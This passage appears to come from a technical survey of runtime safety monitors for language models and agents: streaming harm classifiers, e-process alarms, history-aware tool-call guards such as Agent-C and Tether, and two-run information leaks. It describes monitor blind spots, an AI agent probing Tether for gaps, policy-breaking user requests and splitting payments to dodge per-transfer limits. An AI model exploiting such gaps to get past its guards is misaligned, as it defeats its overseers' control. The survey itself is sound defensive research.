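To train such a classifier, developers need to know at which token an answer becomes harmful, and people often disagree about that. Two systems from 2025 get their labels in different ways.

Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, built Qwen3Guard-Stream. To label its training data, Qwen had several language models continue each unsafe answer from every token. If a classifier for full answers flags at least 85% of the continuations from a token, that token is a candidate for where the answer becomes unsafe. But models can produce harmful text from a harmless beginning, so a large model then checks whether the text up to that token is already unsafe. The first token that fails both tests marks the boundary, and every token from there on gets the answer's label. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when it flags two tokens in a row.

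The usual measure for such classifiers is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of harmful answers caught). On English answers, the three sizes of the streaming monitor averaged between 79.2 and 81.8, two to three points below the versions that read full answers, which averaged between 82.0 and 83.9.

Qwen measured how promptly its monitor flagged unsafe content, but not what share of the answer the monitor had read by then. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first token the monitor flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. When the text included the model's reasoning, the monitor detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

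After an alarm, a system can have the model retry part of the answer instead of ending it. In another of Qwen's tests, the system kept a buffer of 40 tokens and, after an alarm, rolled the text back and let the model try again up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, a small model's share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for 70 extra tokens on average.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled the training data for their Streaming Content Monitor by part of speech. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in about 29,000 answers. Nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences were then labelled harmful, but words such as "of" and "and" were not. This method is crude, since it labels "email" harmful in any sentence about hacking an email account, but it worked better than two more elaborate methods they tried.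 During training, the monitor also learns to judge the whole answer, and it is penalised if it judges an answer harmful but none of its tokens harmful. In use, it stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens in total, with k = 4 in the main tests.

The table shows F1 scores averaged over harmful and harmless answers. The middle column shows the scores for a classifier that was trained on full answers but run on every prefix.

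| Model size | Full-answer classifier, full answer | Full-answer classifier, every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The monitor read an average of 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it, and it caught about half of the harmful answers within their first 10%. Its lead in the last row is weak evidence that it is better, because the largest full-answer classifier did worse than the smaller ones. The test data also make the monitor look better than it would in ordinary use, because 44% of the answers in the collection were harmful, a far higher share than usual. The largest version of the monitor wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless answers. If only one answer in 100 were harmful, about 70% of its alarms would be false.

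### How much of an answer is enough

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, studied how early harm becomes visible. Seven open models answered about 6,000 prompts, and another language model labelled the 41,944 answers. Only 3.7% were harmful, although about half of the prompts carried a malicious label. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. The prompt alone is therefore a poor guide to what a given model will write. (Part of the mismatch comes from the labels. In two of the four prompt collections, "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, which isn't the same as a request for something harmful.)

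The researchers then gave five classifiers, all trained on full answers, only the first part of each answer. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.04 for guessing on these data. After 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer scores. The best one, a version of Llama Guard, scored 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 at the end. The high early scores are plausible because a refusal differs from an answer that starts with "Sure! Here is how" from the first words.

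Each of these figures comes from a single check at a fixed point in the answer. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that checks repeatedly and stops at the first alarm, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate for whole answers.

### False alarms over a thousand tokens

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each harmless token with a probability of 0.01%, independently of the others, and a single flag stops the answer. The chance that it stops a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens is

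1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens has a 63% chance of stopping a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens. This calculation uses LeCun's formula with false alarms in place of errors. To stop no more than 1% of harmless answers of this length, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one token in 100,000.

In practice, a monitor's scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, because the prefixes it scores differ by only one token. A monitor that wrongly flags one token therefore tends to flag many others nearby, so the same number of false flags falls on fewer answers. The table shows how often three stopping rules stop a harmless answer when the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, either independently or in unbroken runs of 20.

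| Stopping rule | Independent flags, 1,000 tokens | Independent flags, 5,000 tokens | Runs of 20, 1,000 tokens | Runs of 20, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 63% | 99% | 5% | 22% |
| Four flags in total | 2% | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Two flags in a row | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

Waiting for several flags before raising an alarm works well against isolated errors, but not against a passage that the monitor misclassifies as a whole. A total count also becomes less useful in long answers, because isolated false flags eventually reach the threshold of four. Correlation between errors lowers the false-alarm rate here, but the rate still grows with length.

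Li and colleagues' results show a similar effect. Their largest full-answer classifier wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers when it read each one once, at the end. When it read every prefix, it wrongly stopped 37% of them, even though it stopped an answer only after flagging ten tokens. Part of the increase must come from training the classifier only on finished answers.

Waiting also lowers recall and lets readers see more of a harmful answer before it stops. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, but recall fell from about 99% to 91%. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured such delays for monitors that look for made-up facts. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor that scored each token separately took 31 tokens to raise the alarm, while one that accumulated evidence took 11 to 13, counting only detected cases. Most of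 the improvement came from a better score for each token, and only about a quarter came from accumulation.

A monitor can also check less often. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each completed sentence and releases only those that pass. If errors are independent and each check has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a 1,000-token answer with 50 sentences has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for a full sentence causes a short delay but gives the classifier more information than a single word does.

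### Harm that no single token contains

Harm does not always have a definite place in the text, although token labels assume it does. For example, an answer may state a dangerous myth about a medicine in one sentence and refute it in the next. Whether "Yes, that's a safe dose" is dangerous depends on the question, since the answer contains no suspicious word. *FreoStream* (2026) says that monitors block sensitive but harmless answers and miss some harmful ones because they cannot see the text still to come. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that the largest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts too strongly to the meaning of individual tokens.

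"The answer never contains a working recipe for a poison" is a bad-prefix property, because once the recipe appears, nothing written later can undo the violation. "The answer as a whole doesn't mislead the reader" is not, because a later sentence can correct a misleading one. A monitor that stops the answer at the first misleading sentence also prevents that correction.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) treats the problem as forecasting, so its monitor judges a partial answer by what is likely to follow. This resembles the quantity V from grammar-constrained decoding, the chance that a prefix leads to a legal ending. Forecasting lets the monitor stop an answer earlier, but the monitor will sometimes stop text that is harmless and would have stayed so. Qwen's second check, in which a model reads only the prefix, is meant to keep such cases out of the training labels.

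Other designs give the monitor more context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the output together with the prompt and the conversation. The earlier system's output classifier received only the output, so it could miss harmful text that looks harmless in isolation. *PGuard* (2026) uses the internal representations that the generating model already computes while it processes the prompt and writes the answer. Better context should reduce errors in each check, but both kinds of monitor still check each answer many times.

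### An alarm level for the whole run

Statisticians can test after every step without letting false alarms build up by using an e-process, a running score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) defines it so that this limit on the expected value must hold for any rule about when to stop looking. The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

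Ville's inequality limits how often such a score gets high by luck. If nothing is wrong,

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% over the entire run, the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching €20, which happens with probability q. The average final amount is then at least 20q euros. Since this average can't exceed €1, q is at most 1/20, however long the run is.

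Likelihood ratios provide a score of this kind. Suppose a checker marks each step of an agent's run as "fine" or "suspicious". It marks 10% of steps as suspicious in runs that will succeed and 40% in runs that will fail, independently at each step. The score starts at 1, and each mark multiplies it by the ratio of the mark's probability in failing runs to its probability in successful ones:

- suspicious: 0.4 / 0.1 = 4
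- fine: 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3

In a successful run, the average factor is 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · 2/3 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1. If the marks are suspicious, fine, suspicious and suspicious, the score goes to 4, 2.7, 10.7 and 42.7, which triggers the alarm at the fourth step. A run with one suspicious mark in ten steps ends with a score of 0.1. Stopping at the first suspicious mark would end 88% of successful 20-step runs, while stopping when the score reaches 20 ends at most 5% of successful runs of any length.

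The rule misses many failures in short runs. In a five-step run, the score reaches 20 only if at least three marks are suspicious, which happens in 32% of failing runs. Longer runs provide more evidence, and the score in a failing run typically reaches 20 after about ten steps.

The method also works if the marks are correlated, provided the probabilities it uses are correct. Each factor then compares the probabilities of the new mark given all earlier marks, and its average in a successful run is still 1. By the chain rule, the product of the factors is the ratio of the probabilities of the whole sequence.

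Repeating an ordinary significance test as data come in raises the chance of a false alarm. In a simulation in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), the false-alarm rate of a repeated test rose to about 24% after 200 data points, and it approaches 100% if testing never stops. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting changes in an AI model that grades other models' outputs. When nothing had changed, a commonly used rolling test raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams from one dataset and 67% from another, compared with 3% for an e-process.

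### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply this idea to agents. Their method, first released in December 2025, uses the scores that a verifier gives after each step to decide when to declare that the run will fail. They tested it with three agents, using three sets of mathematics problems and three of knowledge questions, including medical ones. Two of the agents called tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 acted as the verifier by estimating their chance of success after each call. The third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, and its verifier was a smaller model trained to judge such steps. None of the verifiers was very good. Depending on the dataset, they scored a successful run above a failing one 59% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

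Nobody knows the true probabilities of these scores, so E-valuator estimates the likelihood ratio from labelled runs. A simple statistical model predicts success from the scores so far, and Bayes' rule turns the prediction into a ratio. Estimation errors may make the ratio average more than 1 in successful runs, and Ville's inequality then no longer applies.

E-valuator therefore sets its alarm level from a separate set of successful runs instead of using 1/α. It records the highest value the ratio reached in each run, then chooses a level that only about a fraction α of such runs would exceed, with a safety margin for chance. Because it uses the highest value from the whole run, the limit on false alarms still covers every step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that this guarantee is weaker, since an unlucky set of calibration runs can break it, but that the alarm can also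 be less conservative and catch more failures.

E-valuator stayed within the chosen false-alarm limit on all six datasets. The table shows the results with a 40% limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
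| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A 40% limit on false alarms is very lax, and E-valuator stopped nearly a third of the runs that would have succeeded. The third method's false-alarm rate was far below the limit, so the two methods aren't compared at equal false-alarm rates. Still, on every dataset, E-valuator caught at least as many failures as any other method that stayed within the limit.

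The token savings were modest. On one set of mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy. The methods based on the verifier's score alone did worse and used more than 98% of the tokens to reach comparable accuracy. E-valuator's best result on any dataset was 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

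The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can swap the two hypotheses to limit misses instead, but then nothing limits false alarms. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proposes training the monitor to have few false alarms and a high detection rate, instead of only calibrating its scores afterwards.

Strict limits also need a lot of calibration data. With the settings in these experiments, a 5% limit needs at least 116 successful runs to set the alarm level, and a 1% limit needs 765. With fewer, E-valuator never raises an alarm. These runs have to resemble the ones in deployment, so a new agent, a new verifier or a different mix of tasks can void the guarantee. The experiments ended a run at the first alarm. If a system instead blocks one step and lets the agent continue, the block changes what the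 agent does next, so calibration runs without blocking no longer represent its behaviour.

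## Tool calls checked against an agent's history

An agent may need to open a credentials file to log in to a server, and it may also need to send email. A guard that checks each tool call on its own would allow both. But if the agent sends an email after opening the file, it may leak the credentials, and a guard can only catch this if it keeps a record of earlier calls.

### Predicting a leak a few steps ahead

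In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict such leaks. They had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 tasks in a simulated workplace, most of them about ten times, for 357 runs in total. After each step, their program recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. Twelve rules converted this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

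They model the risk level as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. From the mild level, for example, agents stayed at mild 74% of the time, rose to elevated 13% of the time and went straight to a violation 13% of the time. A run never leaves the violated level, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Applying the probabilities repeatedly gives the chance of a violation within the next few steps. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

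In this model, every agent that runs forever eventually commits a violation, because its risk level never falls and every level has some chance of leading to one. This is LeCun's formula without recovery, and it matters little for runs that average eight steps.

SafetyDrift raises an alarm when the predicted chance of a violation passes a threshold. On 72 held-out runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps early, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged one step at a time caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When its prompt included the three most recent actions, the model caught 57.9% of the violations but flagged 47.1% of the safe runs.

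However, violations were very unevenly distributed across the types of task:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every communication and data-handling run, and no others, would catch 97% of violations and flag 12% of safe runs. SafetyDrift has access to the task type, so its results don't show that tracking the agent's history helped. The labels are also crude, because they count an email as a leak if the agent accessed sensitive data earlier, even if the agent removed that data before sending.

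Designers must also decide how to respond to an alarm. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) used a similar chain to predict when household agents would become unsafe. Prompting the agent again after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed than with prompting.

### What a guard with memory can enforce

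A guard can also apply a fixed rule to the history instead of predicting violations, but only some rules can be enforced without exception this way. Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only bad-prefix properties. The monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so if a run breaks a rule but after each step the agent could still have gone on to comply, halting it at any point would also halt a run that would have complied.

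*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the result to agents that use tools. The guard sees each proposed call before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or replace it, and the run continues after a block. Ray requires the guard to prevent every violation without blocking or changing any call in a compliant run. A guard can do this if and only if the policy is a bad-prefix property and a program can determine from the history whether the next call would violate it. Letting the guard replace calls or make random decisions doesn't make any more policies enforceable.

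A daily transfer cap meets both conditions. Suppose an agent may send each recipient at most €1,000 a day. The guard keeps a total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the new total is within the cap. If the agent sends a recipient €600 in the morning, the guard blocks a €500 transfer to the same recipient that afternoon but allows a €400 one. The cap therefore holds for any number of transfers, by the same induction as the €100 budget in the first section. A guard without memory could only limit the size of each transfer, and an agent could get around that by splitting a large payment. The guard also needs a clock that the agent can't change.

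"Every payment is eventually confirmed" isn't a bad-prefix property, because a missing confirmation could still come. If a guard blocks a proposed payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed the payment at the next step. If the guard allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the money has already been sent. Holding the payment until the confirmation arrives would solve the problem, but only where payments can wait. Adding a deadline makes the rule a bad-prefix property, but a guard still can't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. In practice, a developer can enforce a different rule that requires confirmation before payment.

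Developers also want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. If counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. The transfer cap and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access" meet these conditions.

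### Asking a solver before every call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. Developers write the rules in a small language with predicates such as Before, After and Forall. One rule for a shop's customer service agent allows it to look up an order only if an earlier call identified the user by email and that user owns the order. Rules can also refer to the arguments and results of earlier calls and query the shop's database, so a rule can require that a refund go to the original payment method or to a gift card.

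When the model proposes a call, Agent-C combines the rules, the history and the new call into one logical formula, which can be true only if the run can continue after that call in a way that satisfies every rule. Agent-C passes the formula to a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. If the solver confirms that such a continuation exists, the call goes ahead. If it finds that none exists, or gives no answer within two minutes, Agent-C rejects the call. Masking tokens to fit a grammar also relies on testing whether a valid continuation exists.

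The model then generates another attempt. With an open model, Agent-C deletes the tokens of the rejected call and resumes from that point, with a penalty that discourages the same violation. Commercial providers don't reveal the full next-token distribution, so with their models Agent-C must resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt so that the model can take a different approach.

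The proof that this works uses induction on the calls in a run. At the start, the agent has made no calls and can still satisfy the rules. Agent-C executes a call only after the solver confirms that the history with that call added can still satisfy them, so the rules can still be satisfied after every call. When the agent tries to finish, the solver checks that the history satisfies the rules with no further calls, so every run that passes this check complies. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the database between the check and the call.

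The final check is needed for rules such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". Agent-C has to let the agent open the file, because the agent can still close it later. If the agent tries to finish without closing it, the run ends in an error state, which the theorem doesn't cover. Agent-C can therefore detect that a required call is missing, but can't force the agent to make it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows results for the shop, which had 115 ordinary tasks and 17 in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call, and AgentSpec applies hand-written rules.

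| Model and guard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
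| GPT-5, no guard | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Agents completed more tasks with the guard than without it. This result is more interesting than full compliance, which the theorem already implies if the software has no bugs. The gain is partly because the measure doesn't count tasks that an agent broke a rule to complete. On the airline tasks, however, Qwen3-32B completed fewer with Agent-C (35.8%) than with AgentSpec (38.7%). Across both settings, an ordinary task took this model an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

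*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another guard that uses a solver, with rules taken from the written instructions that come with an agent's add-on skills. In one example, a driving system must validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it to find moving objects. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver's answers are exact, so the errors presumably come from translating the instructions into rules or from interpreting the agent's raw tool calls.

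### Proving that no permitted sequence leads to a leak

Agent-C relies on each tool's effects being known. But a coding agent often has one tool that runs any command, and a command that starts a script could read or send almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) addresses this by observing what each command does before letting it take effect.

Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It translates the record into a short list of actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

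Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the guard should block only the second. Tether gives each file a label, from public to secret, and copying a file also copies its label. The report is now labelled sensitive, so a rule that allows only public files to leave the machine blocks the second upload. The rule also blocks the upload if the agent first moves the list through ten temporary files.

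The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read, has a label too. Reading a file raises the context's label to at least the file's, and whatever the agent writes gets at least the context's label. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real transfer.

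Sistla and colleagues used a policy with 24 rules, enough for a gap to go unnoticed. They wrote it in Lean, so the code that runs as the guard is also the code the proofs are about. A language model searches for the proofs, and Lean checks them. The team proved seven statements about permitted action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never leaves the machine. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after it has read sensitive or untrusted data.

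A third statement is that no secret data ever enters the agent's context. The core of the proof is an induction over the agent's actions. At the start, the context's label is at most "sensitive", one level below "secret". Only two actions can raise this label: reading from a file and receiving data from the network. The policy denies both if the source has a secret label, so every permitted action keeps the context's label at "sensitive" or below. The full theorem also tracks the data itself, which rules out a secret losing its label on the way.

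The proofs cover the abstract actions, not the software that infers them from a command's behaviour. Sistla and colleagues tested that software with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get around the guard. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found.

They then replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and system administration tasks. The table compares Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command.

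| Monitor | Attacks stopped, of 344 | Harmless runs stopped, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Most of Tether's 74 false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected system files. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every file, which also opens secret files. If only one run in 1,000 were an attack, about 98% of the runs that Tether stopped would be harmless.

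The perfect detection rate applies only to runs in which Tether can trace and model every action. This excludes runs with background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy can block those outright. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing it on runs from these collections, so the results on new tasks may be worse. They report that the tracing tool slowed their experiments significantly and suggest replacing it with a faster one. Because Tether checks one run at a time, it can't precisely enforce a property that compares two runs.

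### General rules on existing logs

Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy for particular tasks. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules on logs that other researchers had published. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They ran no agents, and instead fed the logs to an existing monitor that checks rules about the timing and order of events.

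| Logs | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs of GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |

On AgentDojo, the monitor flagged 52% of the successful attacks early enough to prevent the final harmful call, and another 18% only at that call. Its false-alarm rate is far too high for it to block calls automatically. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable only for selecting runs for human review.

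The main cause is that the logs contain almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs has one, and only 6 of the 483 STAC runs do. AgentDojo's users send one message at the start and never get a chance to approve anything. On these logs, "no payment without approval" amounts to "no payment", and a simple list of risky tools would give the same results. In τ-bench, the collection of customer service tasks that Kamath and colleagues also used, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain a user's approval before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection.

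The AgentDojo and STAC logs also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". Where the logs contained useful history, using it made the rules more precise. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against every unapproved payment flagged 79% of the successful attacks and 44% of the harmless runs. A rule against payments to recipients who had never appeared in the account records flagged 70% of the attacks and 24% of the harmless runs. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but on 700 harmless runs from many models, the second rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

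### Rules that depend on a judgement

A program can add up transfers exactly, but it can't decide with certainty whether an email contains personal data, so a guard for the rule "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" has to rely on a classifier. Ray's theorem applies only if the classifier is always right. Otherwise the chance of a miss grows over a run, as the chance of an error does in LeCun's formula. If the classifier misses 1% of violations, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempted violations gets through is about 63%.

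One remedy is to set the classifier's threshold using examples of known violations. To keep the risk of missing any violation over T steps to at most δ, the union bound requires a miss rate of at most δ/T per violation. For a 10% risk over 20 steps, the miss rate can be at most 0.5%, and the standard calibration method needs at least 199 example violations to certify that. Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor of T, as it did for E-valuator, but the calibration runs have to resemble the runs in use.

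Ray tested 23 classifiers on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. With a target miss rate of 5%, the calibrated guard blocked everything, whichever classifier it used. This is weak evidence about the classifiers, because each calibration used only half of the 35 harmful instructions and a 5% target needs at least 19. With a 10% target, the guard based on one of the better classifiers still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

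### What the agent tries after a block

Replaying a recorded run shows which calls a guard would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a guard. After a block, one continues harmlessly, while the other may attempt a new violation. No amount of data from unguarded runs can be used to distinguish them, so such data can't show how much a guard will have to block.

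Ray ran a small agent on 949 test cases with and without a guard. A strict guard reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient guard blocked 12% of the calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance.

In a separate comparison on 389 cases, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient guard and 22 only with it. Ray takes these 22 as proof that blocking changed the agent's behaviour, but some may have another cause, since two runs of the same agent can differ even without a guard.

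This problem affects estimates of how many tasks an agent will complete, and any guard that relies on a fallible classifier. It doesn't affect the proofs for Agent-C and Tether, because they cover every sequence of calls the agent might attempt. Kamath and colleagues measured completed tasks with the guard running, so their figures include the agents' reactions to it. The main results for Tether and the tests by Kekatos and colleagues come from recorded runs, so they leave those reactions out.

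### Harms that no rule mentions

A proof about a policy covers only the harms that the policy describes. In 136 of the 483 STAC runs, the final action, such as changing a calendar or a spam filter, fell under none of the five general rules. A developer can add rules for such actions once someone notices the gap. VIGIL found a similar gap in NVIDIA's collection of skills. The defect, which NVIDIA acknowledged, appeared only when an agent combined several skills.

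Some harms are difficult to express as rules about actions. For example, an agent that has permission to edit a program can insert a flaw into it, and the guard will allow the change because edits are permitted. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the runs in one of their collections and 22% in the other can't be judged without reading the content. On R-Judge, a collection in which much of the harm is bad advice or disclosed private information, the general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones.

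## A leak that shows only when two runs are compared

A guard that records an agent's earlier calls in a run can catch a leak only if that run contains the evidence. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that leaves no evidence in any single run.

Their example is an assistant that schedules a team meeting. It may tell colleagues which slots in the user's calendar are free, but not why the other slots are busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run, the same slots are free, but the busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

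Both offers name a free slot and mention no reasons, so each run looks correct. The hidden reason is the only difference between the two situations, so unless the assistant chose at random, that reason must have influenced the offer. A colleague who knew the assistant's habits could then infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

### Rules about pairs of runs

The theory behind this example comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), which defined noninterference, the requirement that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees. The test is to delete the first group's commands from a record of everyone's commands and run the system again. The second group must see exactly the same output as before.

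Strict noninterference would make the assistant useless, because the free slots are private information too and the offer has to depend on them. Pandey and colleagues therefore let the user's purpose determine which information may pass. For any two runs, their rule is

same request and same free slots ⇒ same offer

Someone has to decide what the offer may depend on and which parts of the offer count, such as the slots, the recipient and any explanation. For realistic tasks, these decisions can take a lot of human judgement.

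Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* why such a rule isn't a property of single runs. A system satisfies an ordinary property if each of its runs is permitted. A hyperproperty specifies which whole systems are permitted, treating each system as the set of all runs it can produce. For example, a service may be required to have an average response time of at most one second over all its runs. A run with a five-second delay is acceptable if the other runs are fast enough, so nobody can judge that run alone.

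Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if every violation shows up in some group of at most k partial runs. The scheduling rule is 2-safety, because two runs are enough to prove a violation. A bad-prefix property is the case k = 1.

### Why a single-run monitor can't find the leak

Any single run of the assistant could also have come from an assistant that complies with the rule. For example, the run in which it offers slot 11 could have come from an assistant that offers slot 11 whenever the same slots are free, whatever the reasons for the busy ones. Flagging that run would be a false alarm if the compliant assistant had produced it.

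The same argument applies to every possible run, since no run can differ from itself. A monitor that checks only one run and never raises a false alarm can't flag anything, so it detects no violation of this kind. Making the monitor more capable or giving it access to the hidden reasons wouldn't help. Any single-run monitor that catches such leaks must also flag some runs that a compliant assistant could produce.

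The argument depends on the assistant having a choice. If another rule requires it to always offer the earliest free slot, the free slots determine the offer, and a guard can check this in a single run. That would be a simple solution for scheduling, but no comparable rule can determine every word of an email.

### Assistants that choose at random

Language models usually sample their output, so two runs can differ by chance. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose between slots 10 and 11, a difference between two offers reveals nothing about the hidden reasons. For a randomised agent, the hidden reasons must therefore not change the probability of any offer.

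Checking that the same outputs remain possible is not enough to rule out a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs the original could have produced, but it leaks the secret every time.

A single run can't show whether a randomised agent leaks either, because an assistant that tosses a coin can produce the same offer as one that leaks. Comparing many runs provides evidence but never certainty, because any finite set of results that fits a compliant assistant also fits one that leaks very slightly.

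Small leaks take many runs to detect. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that the number of runs needed for each hidden reason grows as 1/d², where d is the change in probability. Suppose an interview raises the chance of slot 11 from 50% to 60%. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change needs about 390 runs with the interview and 390 without it. If the chance rises only to 51%, the test needs about 39,000 of each.

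The tester must also decide which parts of the output to compare. In Xu's experiments, an assistant serving several customers sometimes gave one customer another's personal data. Comparing only the requested item, such as a delivery address, caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies because their wording varied between runs.

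Imagining the second run can't replace carrying it out. When Xu told monitors to imagine it, their accuracy was 50.4%, no better than chance. The same comparison with a real second run reached 90.0%.

### Nine judges and a live agent

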